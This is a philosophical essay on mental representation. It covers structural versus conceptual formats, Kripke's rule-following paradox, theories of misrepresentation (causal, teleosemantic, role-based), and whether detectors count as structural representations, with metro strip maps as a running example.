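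This dispute bears on generality because a map can convey "every" only if leaving something off the map means that it isn't there. Unless the strip rules out a fifth station, its four lift symbols don't mean that every station has a lift. If Blumson is right, passengers infer from the mapmaker's helpfulness that there is no fifth station, and the strip represents only that four particular stations have lifts. Camp thinks the answer varies between maps. Nobody faults a sketched route to a party for leaving out a petrol station. But a passenger who missed her stop because it wasn't on the operator's official map would probably call the map wrong, not just unhelpful.

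### Content-specific and content-general combination

Shea explains these limits in a way that applies to thoughts as well as maps. In a review that shares its title with Shea's 2024 book, *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) describes the book's subject as a kind of reasoning that depends on the form of thoughts and not on what they are about. Such reasoning needs parts that can recur in many thoughts, and Shea calls these parts concepts. *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the book, gives the example of inferring that some plants are purple from the premise that lavender is a purple plant. The same inference works for any plant and any colour.

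In Shea's terms, structural representations combine in a content-specific way. On the metro strip, putting two marks next to each other both joins them into one representation and represents the stations as neighbours. A mapmaker therefore can't also use adjacency to show that A is busier than B, and would have to give a meaning to some other feature, such as the height of the marks. Likewise, co-activation of place cells already represents nearness, so it can't also represent that one place is safer than another. In a sentence, by contrast, a speaker can replace "is next to" with "is busier than" and leave everything else as it was. Shea calls this content-general combination, and thinks it explains why conceptual thought satisfies something like Evans's constraint. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) similarly argue in *Mapping content* that cognitive maps are unlike beliefs and desires and are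 more plausibly non-conceptual.

Shea takes the simpler view that predication joins a name and a predicate without standing for anything itself, but one might reply that it is a very general kind of structural representation. In "A is closed", the relation between the name and the predicate might stand for instantiation, the relation between a station and a property it has. Shea objects that this invites a regress associated with the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Station A, the property of being closed and instantiation could all exist without A being closed, so something further would have to join them, and if that were another relation, it would need joining too. Shea also argues that even if predication does stand for instantiation, this places almost no limit on what people can say, whereas standing for nearness or adjacency places a tight one.

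Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, defend the structural reading. They think the regress is a problem for the metaphysics of properties, which a theory of representation doesn't have to solve. The link between "that orange" and "is round" can correspond to whatever it is for an orange to be round. They also argue that limits on combination come in degrees. Anything in space can be above something else, but fewer things can be inside one another, because some are too big or too solid. Predication would then be at the permissive end of a continuum, with sensory simulations towards the other end.

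In *Author's Reply to Commentaries*, Shea agrees that there is a mapping between sentences and what they represent, but points out that nearly every system of representations has one. A structural representation in Shea's sense also requires that a relation between vehicles itself represent a relation between things. Shea adds that staying neutral about metaphysics means allowing that an orange and its roundness may not stand in any relation.

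Shea is more sympathetic to a continuum. A system might begin with separate representations of bumping, hitting and pushing, then come to represent any visible contact that causes something, and finally causation in general. As Camp suggested to Shea, a way of combining representations that once meant "causes" could keep losing its specific meaning until it could link almost anything. Predication isn't quite the end of this process, because there are other ways to join words. Some linguists posit a still more general operation, Merge, which joins any two elements into a larger one.

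If this is right, there need not be a sharp boundary between structural and sentence-like formats. But the structural account gains little by including predication. A passenger can learn something about the stations from adjacent marks on the strip because adjacency has a specific meaning. The more kinds of fact a relation between vehicles can express, the less anyone can learn from the relation alone. In "A is closed", nearly all the information comes from the words. A theorist who extends structural representation this far still has to explain what gives the words their content.

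Shea allows that people think in more than one format. In *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022), concepts plug into the structure of a thought at one end and into structural representations at the other. So a passenger who thinks "suppose station B is closed" can use her mental map of the line to work out another route.

Machery sees a problem in how the book identifies concepts. Shea holds that two occurrences are of the same concept because they connect to the same lasting body of information. But if reasoning depends only on form, a reasoner must be able to tell from the vehicles alone that "lavender" in one premise is the same concept as "lavender" in the next. Shea suggested to Machery that a concept might keep the same vehicle within one episode of reasoning but not across episodes. Machery asks why, if that is possible, it couldn't also keep the same vehicle across episodes.

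### Variables, rules and finite use

Semantic accounts can explain generality much more easily, at least at first. "Every station has a lift" becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is a station, then *x* has a lift", which is true if and only if "if *x* is a station, then *x* has a lift" is true whatever *x* refers to. This rule works for any number of stations, whether or not anyone has a list of them.

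Role theorists can say the same thing with two rules of inference. The first allows a thinker to infer "A has a lift" from "every station has a lift" and "A is a station", whatever name replaces "A". The second allows a thinker to conclude that every station has a lift after deriving "A has a lift" from "A is a station", as long as the derivation doesn't depend on which station A is. The second rule puts Berkeley's way of reasoning with a triangle into a form that logicians can check.

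But these rules cover indefinitely many cases, and a thinker has only ever dealt with a limited number. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that she is following one rule and not another that gives the same answers in every case she has dealt with. He said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein made that argument.

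Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function with this definition:

- if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quaddition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he doubts that any fact about her makes "plus" stand for addition rather than quaddition. She may reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she quotes in the same way. Kripke extends the problem to ordinary words, imagining that "table" might have meant "tabair", which applies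 to any table not at the bottom of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there.

### Can dispositions decide?

Kripke makes two objections to the natural answer that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. On this answer, she would have said 125 yesterday, too, if somebody had asked her.

The first is that her dispositions are finite. At one digit a second, writing out a ten-billion-digit answer to a sum would take her more than 300 years, so she has no disposition to give the right answer. A function that agrees with addition on every sum she could finish, but not on longer ones, therefore fits her dispositions as well as addition does.

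The second is that her dispositions include mistakes. To work out 68 + 57 in columns, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. If she tends to forget the carried 1 when she is tired, she is disposed to answer 115. On the simple theory, 115 is the correct answer for what she means by "plus" when she is tired, so she hasn't made a mistake. The theorist wants to count only her dispositions to answer correctly, but which answers are correct depends on which function she means, which is what the theory has to explain.

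One reply is to idealise and say that the person would give the sum if she had enough time, paper and memory. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would do, and that she might go mad. Jerry Fodor answered in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would happen if molecules met the laws' conditions. This is a fair defence of idealisation in general, but Paul Boghossian's objection in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) is harder to meet. The ideal conditions must exclude every belief that could lead a person to misapply a word, and it is hard to list those beliefs without mentioning what her words and thoughts mean.

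Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) gives a better answer to the objection from finitude. A person who adds in columns needs only to know the 100 sums of two single digits, how to carry, and how to move one column to the left, not to have a separate disposition for each sum. Repeated often enough, these steps give the sum of any two numbers, though she would die before finishing most of these sums. To quadd, she would also need a disposition to check whether either number is 57 or more, which she lacks.

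Blumson uses an idea of Evans's that supports this reply. A language of ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences, and a theorist could give their meanings with twenty rules, one for each word, or with a hundred, one for each sentence. The correct set has one rule for each separate disposition that speakers have. If a speaker who forgets one name stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, she was probably using the twenty rules. Psychologists could test in a similar way whether an adult adds in columns, for example by looking at which sums go wrong when she misremembers 8 + 7.

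The sceptic can still ask why carrying in the ten-billionth column counts as the same step as carrying in the second, if the person adding will never reach that column. A dispositionalist will probably have to say that some ways of going on are more natural than others, as David Lewis said of relations. A tired person who drops the carried 1 follows the steps for a slightly different function, so the dispositionalist still has to explain why her rested procedure determines what she means and the tired one is a mistake.

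Millikan answers that function, in her sense, does this. Her example in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across his eye. No hoverfly has met every possible speed, and many miss the female. Millikan argues that the male still has the biological purpose of following the rule, because his ancestors reproduced when they followed it. A rule with a strange exception for an untried speed would fit the same history, but the exception would play no part in explaining the ancestors' success. People's purposes in arithmetic would have to derive from learning and from more general capacities. This account handles mistakes better than one based on dispositions alone, but it again relies on a view of which rule best explains a limited number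 of successes.

Kripke's Wittgenstein instead gives up the search for a fact about the individual. A community counts someone as meaning addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she says 115. This describes well how people teach arithmetic, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes an answer correct, because a community has only done a limited number of sums, and everyone in it could make the same mistake. Boghossian and others take seriously the possibility that meaning addition is a basic fact that can't be reduced to facts about use. Kripke allowed that this view may in a sense be irrefutable, but he thought it desperate, because it leaves the nature of such a state completely mysterious.

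### Does structure avoid the problem?

A structural representation of addition may seem to need no rule for producing its results, but the sceptic can still ask what those results stand for. If we join a strip with 68 marks to one with 57, the result has 125 marks, whatever anyone intends. But somebody who has only ever joined short strips could have been using them for quaddition, so that a joined strip stands for 5 whenever one of its pieces had 57 or more marks. The physical result is the same on either reading.

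Exploited correspondences leave the same gap. A rat has made only a limited number of journeys, and its success on them fits the hypothesis that co-activation represents nearness. It fits equally well the hypothesis that co-activation represents nearness except between two places that no rat has yet travelled between. Shea requires the rat's brain to respond to co-activation systematically. The rat then deals with old and new cases in the same way, as does the person who adds by working in columns, but this doesn't by itself rule out a strange exception in what the vehicles represent.

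## How can a representation be wrong?

A representation can be wrong only if its vehicle keeps its content while that content fails to fit the target. If a passenger at station A says that the next stop is C when it is B, she is wrong because her words still mean that the next stop is C. If they had come to mean that the next stop is B as soon as she misapplied them, she would have said something true. Likewise, if a rat's brain represents nearness with a strange exception, the rat's map is odd, but the rat hasn't made a mistake.

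### A strip that reads A, C, B, D

Suppose the stations on a metro line run A, B, C, D, but a printer swaps two labels, so the strip map reads A, C, B, D. If each label stands for its usual station, the map gets only one of its three adjacencies right, the one between C and B. If instead the mark labelled "C" stands for station B and the mark labelled "B" stands for station C, all three adjacencies are right, even though the map itself hasn't changed.

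If the strip represents whatever its structure fits best, we have to choose the second reading, and the printer hasn't made an error. By the same reasoning, no strip with four marks in a row could misrepresent which stations on this line are neighbours.

Errors of shape are also hard to explain if content is whatever the structure fits best. Suppose the operator prints a diagram with one mark in the middle, joined to three marks around it. However we assign these marks to the four stations, at most two of the three joined pairs are neighbours. But the diagram perfectly fits other things, such as a town with roads to three villages. On this view, then, the diagram is an accurate map of the town and its villages and has nothing to do with the metro.

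For Cummins, the diagram does represent the town and its villages, and the operator errs by using it for a different target, the metro line. Function helps to fix the target, as in his chess example. Cummins uses the term "intender" for a mechanism that has the function of representing a certain thing.

The same vehicle can therefore be an error in one intender and not in another. Cummins imagines one of Pavlov's dogs, which has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the bell makes it produce a representation of food. This isn't an error if the function of the mechanism responsible is to represent what to expect next, but it would be if the function were to represent what the dog is hearing.

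This explains the error in the diagram but not the one in the misprinted strip. The strip's target is the row of stations, and four marks in a row match four stations in a row, so the strip seems to represent its target correctly. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, raises this problem for the chess program. On a suitable reading, the program's data structure could represent any chess position, including the one it was supposed to represent.

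Millikan's solution is that a representation has to match its target according to a definite rule, which selection or learning has designed the user to apply. Passengers have learned to take "C" for station C, so the strip is wrong. Cummins does not make content depend on the user in this way. He even allows a representation to be correct when it is upside down for the mechanism that uses it. Millikan finds this peculiar, because using a correct representation could then cause a system to break down.

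Millikan's criticism seems right. Before a structural theorist can count the strip as wrong, something outside the structure has to supply both a target and a way of reading the marks. Cummins could reply that the labels are part of the strip's structure, but a label is just another shape on the card, and it takes a rule to connect that shape with a station.

### Degrees of error

Once we have a target and a rule, a structural account can describe errors in some detail. In *More about Error*, Cummins replaces the contrast between correct and incorrect with degrees of accuracy. The table scores five strips by how many of the three adjacencies each shows correctly and how many of the six pairs of stations each puts in the right order from left to right.

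| Strip | Adjacencies right (of 3) | Pairs in the right order (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B, D | 1 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C | 2 | 3 |
| D, C, B, A | 3 | 0 |
| B, D, A, C | 0 | 3 |

The misprinted strip, in the second row, is more accurate than the strip D, A, B, C about order but less accurate about adjacency. So we can't say which is the better map until we know which relation a strip is supposed to show.

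Cummins also separates the size of an error from its seriousness. A passenger who uses the misprinted strip to go from A to D counts two stations in between and gets off at the right stop, but one who wants B counts one station in between and gets off at C. Cummins calls an error forced when the system of representation has no correct option. If the line were a loop, for instance, a row of four marks could show at most three of its four pairs of adjacent stations.

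Inaccuracy differs from falsehood because accuracy depends on the target, while truth depends on the facts. Cummins gives the example of a student who learns that people recognise letters more easily in words or pronounceable non-words than alone. An exam asks which statement best describes this effect, and the student chooses the one that mentions only words, which is true but is the wrong answer. A falsehood can also be correct. Someone proving that there is no largest prime number may begin by supposing that there is one, and it would be a mistake to write down a truth instead.

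### A horse on a dark night

Causal theorists have more trouble with error, because their simplest theory has no separate target. Suppose cows reliably cause a person's mental representation COW, and on a dark night a horse causes it too. If COW means whatever causes it, then it means "cow or horse on a dark night", and the person hasn't made a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises when no one has made a mistake. As Ryder notes, thinking of a bone may lead someone to think of a dog without mistaking the thought of a bone for a dog.

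In the survey *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Charles Wallis (2012) finds the same strategy in all the solutions to the problem of error. Theorists divide a vehicle's occurrences into two groups. Only the right things cause the first group, which fixes the vehicle's content. In the second group, the content is already fixed and error can occur. For example, a theorist might say that COW means whatever causes it in ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. But which conditions are ideal depends on what the representation is about. Ryder points out that recognising a tuba may take good light, whereas recognising a star takes darkness. So it is hard to specify the conditions without already knowing the content.

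Wallis adds that causal theorists idealise differently from physicists. Physicists stop applying the ideal gas law when the pressure is too high for its assumptions to hold. The causal theorist, however, needs the content that COW gets in daylight to apply in the dark too, because that is where the mistakes happen.

Fred Dretske instead proposed that content is fixed while a person is learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's objection, which also applies to the cow example. If a horse had appeared on a dark night just before the lessons ended, it would have caused COW then too. So we could equally say that the pupil learned to represent cows or horses on dark nights. Her teacher meant her to learn about cows, but the theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention, since it is supposed to explain how anyone's thoughts have content.

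Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, does not mention good conditions or teachers. On his theory, COW means "cow" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If anything else causes COW, it does so only because cows do, and cows would still cause COW even if it did not.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the thinker acquired COW.

We can apply the second condition by supposing that each causal link is broken in turn. If cows stopped causing COW, horses on dark nights would stop causing it too, because they cause it only by looking like cows. But if the thinker learned to recognise horses in the dark, horses would stop causing COW and cows would still cause it. So COW means "cow". The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at the bell only because they already salivated at food. Their salivating doesn't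 mean "food".

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several objections. An electrode in the right part of the brain could presumably cause COW whether or not cows do, which violates the second condition. Since neuroscientists could probably produce almost any brain state this way, few representations would satisfy the theory. Another objection concerns things that people can't tell apart. Before chemists distinguished jadeite from nephrite, both minerals caused the same representation, and neither could have stopped causing it without the other. The dependence ran in both directions, so under the theory the representation could not mean either mineral.

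Another objection is that the theory seems to make COW mean the look of a cow rather than cows. If cows cause COW only by looking a certain way, their power to cause it depends on the look's power to do so. The reverse isn't true, since the look would still cause COW if cows changed their appearance. Fodor replied that the sights, sounds and reports that can make people think of cows form an open-ended list, and that such a list can't figure in a law. Ryder observes that this reply works only for thoughts that involve background knowledge, not for simple perceptual states with a fixed set of triggers.

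The most serious objection is that the dependence itself needs an explanation. If horses cause COW only because cows do, the natural explanation is that the thinker mistakes horses for cows, but this explanation already depends on COW meaning cow. Fodor may have correctly described a pattern that contentful states show without explaining why they have content.

Under a simpler test that Robert Rupert proposed in 1999, a representation of a natural kind means the kind that most reliably causes it. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a certain representation on four of the six occasions when a person meets it, a second kind on three of three, and a third kind on one of four. The representation means the second kind, so five of its eight occurrences are errors. This is a good result, because people can be wrong more often than they are right. But a child might think of pigs more reliably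 when someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when she sees a pig, and her representation would then seem to mean the question.

### What the frog gets wrong

Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small dark things that move, such as pellets that experimenters throw past them. A frog that snaps at a pellet seems to have made a mistake, and teleosemanticists can explain this without appealing to good conditions or asymmetric laws. On their view, the frog's visual system has a function and failed to perform it on this occasion. But they disagree about what the frog's visual state represents, so they also disagree about when it is wrong.

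| What is there | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live fly | Right | Right | Right |
| A pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| An edible beetle | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A poisonous fly | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Nothing, but an electrode triggers the state | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. If enough of the small dark things around frogs were flies, frogs that snapped at them did equally well whether we say they were snapping at flies or at small dark things. Millikan and Karen Neander have answered a similar objection about rabbits that freeze when they see dogs. Freezing helps rabbits because dogs, unlike things that merely look like dogs, eat rabbits. Similarly, snapping helps frogs because flies, unlike mere dark specks, feed them.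 But a beetle would feed a frog just as well, so this answer gives more support to the view that the frog represents food than to the view that it represents a fly.

On Neander's informational theory, which she applied to toads, the frog's representation means "small dark moving thing" instead. A frog that snaps at a pellet has then represented it correctly and was just unlucky. That is a reasonable description, since nothing in the frog's eye has malfunctioned. But it implies that a healthy frog hardly ever misrepresents anything, and many people found the frog interesting because it seemed to misrepresent things so easily.

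In the chapter that follows *More about Error*, Cummins objects that an animal can succeed with incorrect representations and fail with correct ones. It may take a trout less effort to treat every small black particle as an insect than to work out which ones are insects, so the wasted snaps are part of a successful policy. A trout that represented the true positions of insects above the water could do worse than other trout, because if its jumping routine already compensates for the way water bends light, it would compensate twice and miss.

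Millikan has an answer to both cases. The trout's snapping policy may be efficient overall, but snapping fed its ancestors only when there was food, so the trout still makes an error when it represents other particles as food. If the jumping routine corrects for the bending of light, the rule for reading the trout's visual state includes that correction, and a state that gave the insect's true position would be wrong by that rule. As with the misprinted strip, Millikan holds that the way a user reads a representation helps determine its content, and Cummins denies this.

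### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp while he was standing nearby. The lightning destroyed his body and, by coincidence, turned the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, left the swamp and seemed to recognise Davidson's friends and speak English. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, and that it did not mean anything by its words.

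Critics have used Swampman, a physical duplicate of Donald Davidson created by chance, against teleosemantics. Swampman has no ancestors and has not learned anything, so its states have no functions and, according to the theory, no content. The theory therefore implies that if Swampman walks into a glass door, it can't have mistaken the door for an open doorway. Yet a neuroscientist would explain the collision exactly as she would if Davidson had walked into the door.

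Millikan accepts this result. Neander compared Swampman to a "swampcow", a creature that forms by chance with all the physical features of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so they would not count it as a cow, whatever our first impression. The comparison shows that a historical theory can reasonably overrule intuitions about imaginary cases. But psychologists may not need to classify brain states by their history, since they want to explain what Swampman does next.

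On Cummins's structural theory, Swampman's brain states represent whatever they match. But if functions depend on history, those states have no targets, so Swampman still can't be wrong. On Shea's account, Swampman has no representations at first. It could begin to have them soon, once learning or simply surviving gives it tasks at which it can succeed or fail.

### Being wrong or meaning something else

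Role theorists have to distinguish making a mistake with a concept from having a different concept. Cummins argues that they can't do this if everything a system does with a representation helps determine what it means. When his chess program applied a description of a stalemate to another position, that use was part of the description's role in the program. So we might as well say that the program was playing another game, "schess", and was right to reject the move.

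A role theorist may reply that only ideal use counts. But we would first need to know which uses are mistakes, the same problem Kripke raises about mistaken dispositions. Excluding uses affected by fatigue, damage or lack of memory is not enough, because, as Cummins points out, people often reason well and still get the wrong answer from misleading information. For example, someone alert and careful may take a white wall for a red one under a hidden red lamp.

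Theorists who count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning can explain error more easily. If "chase" just means "try to catch", a person who infers that dogs never chase cats is wrong about chasing, because that inference isn't part of the meaning. But if someone rejects the inference from "chase" to "try to catch", these theorists have to say he means something else by the word.

Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, makes this hard to accept. A patient has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't occur in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

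Burge says a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis. He then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that can also affect the thigh. There the man's belief may be true, but it isn't a belief about arthritis. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so how his community uses the word must help determine what he is thinking about.

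Fodor and others have challenged this description. Perhaps the patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of both joints and thighs, and is wrong only about which word expresses it. His reaction to the doctor counts somewhat against this reading, because he doesn't reply that he was right about the ailment he had in mind and had just picked the wrong word. But his willingness to defer may show only that he wants to speak as other people do.

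The example also shows why a two-factor theory doesn't automatically explain error. Cummins warns against treating a mismatch between a representation's inner role and its reference as a mistake. The patient's "arthritis" has an unusual role and an ordinary reference both when he worries that he has it in his thigh and when he correctly says that he has it in his ankle.

Appealing to a community works well for words such as "arthritis", for which most people rely on experts. But it can't explain how a rat can misrepresent something, and it isn't enough on its own when the experts are wrong too. If doctors had once agreed that arthritis could spread to the thigh, we would want to say they were all mistaken about the disease. The disease itself, and not just the way people talk about it, would then have to help determine what they meant by the word.

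### Where the standard comes from

Most of these answers start with a relation, such as a structural match or causation, and add a standard of success that the relation does not supply. A structural match does not supply a target or a rule for reading the marks, so Cummins and Millikan both appeal to function. Shea notes that Millikan's theory includes function to make error possible. Causal theorists appeal to good conditions or a teacher, and role theorists appeal to ideal use or a community. Asymmetric dependence and Rupert's test add no outside standard, but the problems with looks and with questions about pigs suggest that causes alone don't pick out the right content. Only teleosemanticists start with a standard of success, though they disagree about whether success for a frog is catching a fly, eating, or detecting something small and dark.

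A structural theorist can borrow less from other theories by following Collins, who separates reference from description so that a representation can be false. Suppose each mark on a strip map refers to the station that caused someone to draw it, while the order of the marks describes the order of the stations. If the stations run A, B, C, D, a strip that reads A, C, B, D is wrong whether or not anyone uses it. But the disjunction problem still arises for the individual marks. If the mapmaker drew the mark for B after glimpsing C in fog, we have to decide whether that mark refers to C or refers to B and was drawn by mistake.

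Cummins argues that cognitive maps help animals because they match the animals' surroundings, not the other way round. A theory that borrows success as its standard of correctness can't give this explanation, because it defines a correct map as one that leads to success.

The best reply is that the two successes happen at different times. Past successes may determine that co-activation in a rat's brain stands for nearness. Whether this rat's map puts the food in the right place is a separate fact, which can explain whether the rat finds the food today. The reply works well for a map, because one rule for reading it covers many places and routes, including routes no rat has taken. It explains less about the frog, whose visual state is either on or off. Saying the state was correct adds little to saying that there was a fly and the frog responded to it.

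## Are structural representations different in kind from detectors?

We may doubt that a frog's visual state represents anything if calling it correct adds little to the fact that there was a fly and the frog responded to it. The philosopher William Ramsey turned this doubt into an argument in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Under what he called the job description challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does a representation's job, so that we need to mention what it stands for to explain how the system works.

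Ramsey thinks that detectors, states that reliably occur when some condition holds, fail this challenge. When a train enters a stretch of track, for example, its wheels short-circuit a current in the rails, which releases a relay and turns a signal red. The relay detects trains. But we can explain why the signal turns red by describing the current, the relay and the lamp, and saying that the relay represents the train adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey compares detectors to the firing pin in a gun, which reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger but doesn't represent the trigger.

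Maps meet the challenge. A passenger who wants station C counts the marks on her strip map and gets off at the second stop after A. We can't explain why counting marks gets her to C without mentioning that the marks stand in for stations. Facchin points out that Ramsey was mainly defending simulations of the kind Cummins described in 1989, such as a machine that keeps track of a shop's stock, but the reasoning is the same.

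The challenge concerns what makes something a representation, not what determines its content, so a structural answer is compatible with a causal theory of content. According to Nirshberg and Shapiro's *Structural and indicator representations* (2020), Ramsey later suggested combining the two in this way. But a structural answer helps only if maps match their targets in a way that detectors don't match what they detect.

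### Does the match cause anything?

Paweł Gładziejewski describes the job of a structural representation in more detail, with four conditions: it must be structurally similar to its target, guide action, be usable offline and allow errors to be detected. In 2017 he and Marcin Miłkowski argued that the match between a structural representation and its target is causally relevant to what the system achieves.

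This isn't obvious, because the passenger responds to the strip and not to its relation to the line. Suppose the operator reroutes the trains overnight so that they stop at C before B. The passenger still has the old strip, so she still gets off at the second stop, which is now B instead of C. Breaking the match changes whether she succeeds, even though she acts as she did before. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use an account of causation on which one thing is causally relevant to another if intervening on the first would change the second. By this standard, the match is causally relevant to her success.

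Nirshberg and Shapiro object that the same is true of detectors. If we make the frog's cell fire when there is no fly, the frog still shoots out its tongue but catches nothing. The link between the cell's firing and flies affects whether the frog eats, not how it acts.

The two sides even use some of the same devices as examples. Many thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms and so switches a furnace on or off. Fred Dretske used this strip to develop his theory of detectors, while Gerard O'Brien uses it as an example of a structural representation. O'Brien argues that the thermostat would still work if the strip's curvature kept matching the temperature without being caused by it, so the match must explain the thermostat's success. Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that Dretske defined indication in terms of probability, not causation. In O'Brien's imaginary case, the strip's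 curvature would still guarantee a particular temperature, so it would still indicate that temperature.

Nirshberg and Shapiro also doubt that either side has shown that content explains success, since a correspondence could explain success without being content. Causal relevance doesn't separate maps from detectors. A structural theorist may say that engineers chose the strip because its curvature matches temperature, but natural selection connected the frog's cell to its tongue because the cell's firing correlated with the presence of flies.

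### From a scale to a switch

Several philosophers have argued that detectors are structural representations. In 2014 Alex Morgan compared a car's oil warning light with its fuel gauge. The light has only two states, but in his view this makes it "just a less discriminating measuring instrument".

Nirshberg and Shapiro support this with a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for each full gram of load, so greater lengths go with greater weights. The next stretches only every two grams, and those after it every four, eight and sixteen. Each scale is less precise than the one before, but a map with less detail is still a map. The last spring has only two lengths and stretches when the load reaches 100 kilograms, so it is a detector of heavy loads. It seems arbitrary to pick one of the earlier springs as the last to match weight structurally.

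A series of small steps can still lead to an important difference. If a spring has four lengths for four ranges of weight, only two of the 24 possible pairings keep the order or exactly reverse it, as with the marks on the metro strip. With three lengths, two of the six pairings do. With two lengths, there are only two pairings, and one keeps the order while the other reverses it. A spring with two lengths therefore always keeps or reverses the order of the weights it distinguishes, and saying so adds nothing to the fact that each length goes with its own range of weights.

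Facchin argued in 2021 that even detectors with two states have a match with what they detect that isn't trivial in this way. Suppose a garage door has a sensor that is on when a car is in the doorway. If cars pass at 2.00 and 2.40, the sensor should be on at those times and off in between, so its states match the cars in their order and spacing in time. Without this match, the sensor wouldn't be detecting the cars.

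This is a real match, and a faulty sensor would lack it. But the match is between the sensor's states over the whole afternoon and what the cars did in that time, while the door's motor responds only to the sensor's present state. The passenger, in contrast, has all four marks in front of her and can count them.

### A thermometer, condition by condition

Thermometers are harder to classify because they have many states. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, describes one whose column of liquid rises in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100 centimetres as the temperature rises from 0 to 100 °C. Considered alone, a height of 20 centimetres is like the state of a detector, since it occurs when the temperature is about 20 °C. But the heights together also preserve the order of the temperatures. A height of 20 centimetres is less than one of 23, just as 20 °C is colder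 than 23 °C, and the same holds for every other pair.

Suppose this thermometer turns on a heater whenever its column is below 20 centimetres. We can compare it with the strip map using Gładziejewski's conditions.

| Condition | Thermometer that controls a heater | Strip map |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Yes, across its possible states | Yes, within a single strip |
| A better match makes success more likely | Yes, since a stuck column leaves the room too hot or too cold | Yes, since a wrong order leads to the wrong stop |
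| Can guide action offline | No, though a medical thermometer that keeps its highest reading comes closer | Yes, since a passenger can plan a trip at home |
| The system can detect errors | Not alone, but it could with a second thermometer | Yes, when the passenger finds herself at the wrong station |

The thermometer seems to meet the first two conditions, and small additions would help it meet the others. In 2021 Facchin concluded that all detectors meet the first two conditions and that some meet all four.

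Facchin has since withdrawn this argument, because Gładziejewski's first condition concerns a single vehicle whose parts match the parts of its target. The strip is such a vehicle, with a mark for every station. The column has only one height at a time, so its match with temperature appears only when we compare that height with others it could have. Facchin calls this second kind of match a structural space, and thinks that the participants in the debate, himself included, kept changing the subject. Ramsey had denied that simulations are detectors, Morgan replied with examples of structural spaces, and Facchin then argued that detectors are maps.

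The distinction explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether detectors meet a structural theorist's requirements. O'Brien and Opie's account of neural networks also concerns a structural space, because it holds that a pattern of activity gets its content from its place among other possible patterns. A structural theorist who excludes the thermometer because its match holds among possible states therefore has to exclude their account too.

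### Relations that are present and relations that are used

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tried to separate the thermometer from the map in another way. They imagined a thermostat whose strip has a shape at 33 °C that is more like its shape at 17 °C than its shape at 34 °C. An engineer could still wire the furnace to respond correctly to each shape, and the room would be just as comfortable. So each state has to go with the right temperature for the thermostat to work, but similar states don't have to go with similar temperatures.

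Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the states still match the temperatures if we use the wiring as a key to read them. For example, a four-by-four grid of cells depicts a square when only the middle four are on. If we rearrange the cells into a single row, they no longer look like a square, but they can still represent one if the system treats the same cells as neighbours when it processes them.

This shows that a structural match doesn't have to be visible in the physical arrangement of the vehicles. But whatever processes the grid's row of cells still treats some of them as neighbours, whereas the rewired thermostat may contain only a separate instruction for each shape, with nothing relating one shape to another. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept a similar point about vervet monkeys. They agree with Shea that the three alarm calls don't form a structural representation as a set, because the monkeys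 make no use of relations between them. But they hold that each call is one on its own, which makes "structural representation" mean little more than "reliable signal".

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, thinks the two sides mean different things by "structural representation". On a loose definition, a structural match only has to help explain how the system uses each vehicle successfully, and most detectors satisfy this. On a stricter definition, the system must also use the relations between vehicles. Artiga adapts a test for this from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. The test is to weaken the match between relations while keeping each vehicle paired with the right condition. If the system then does worse, it was probably using the relations.

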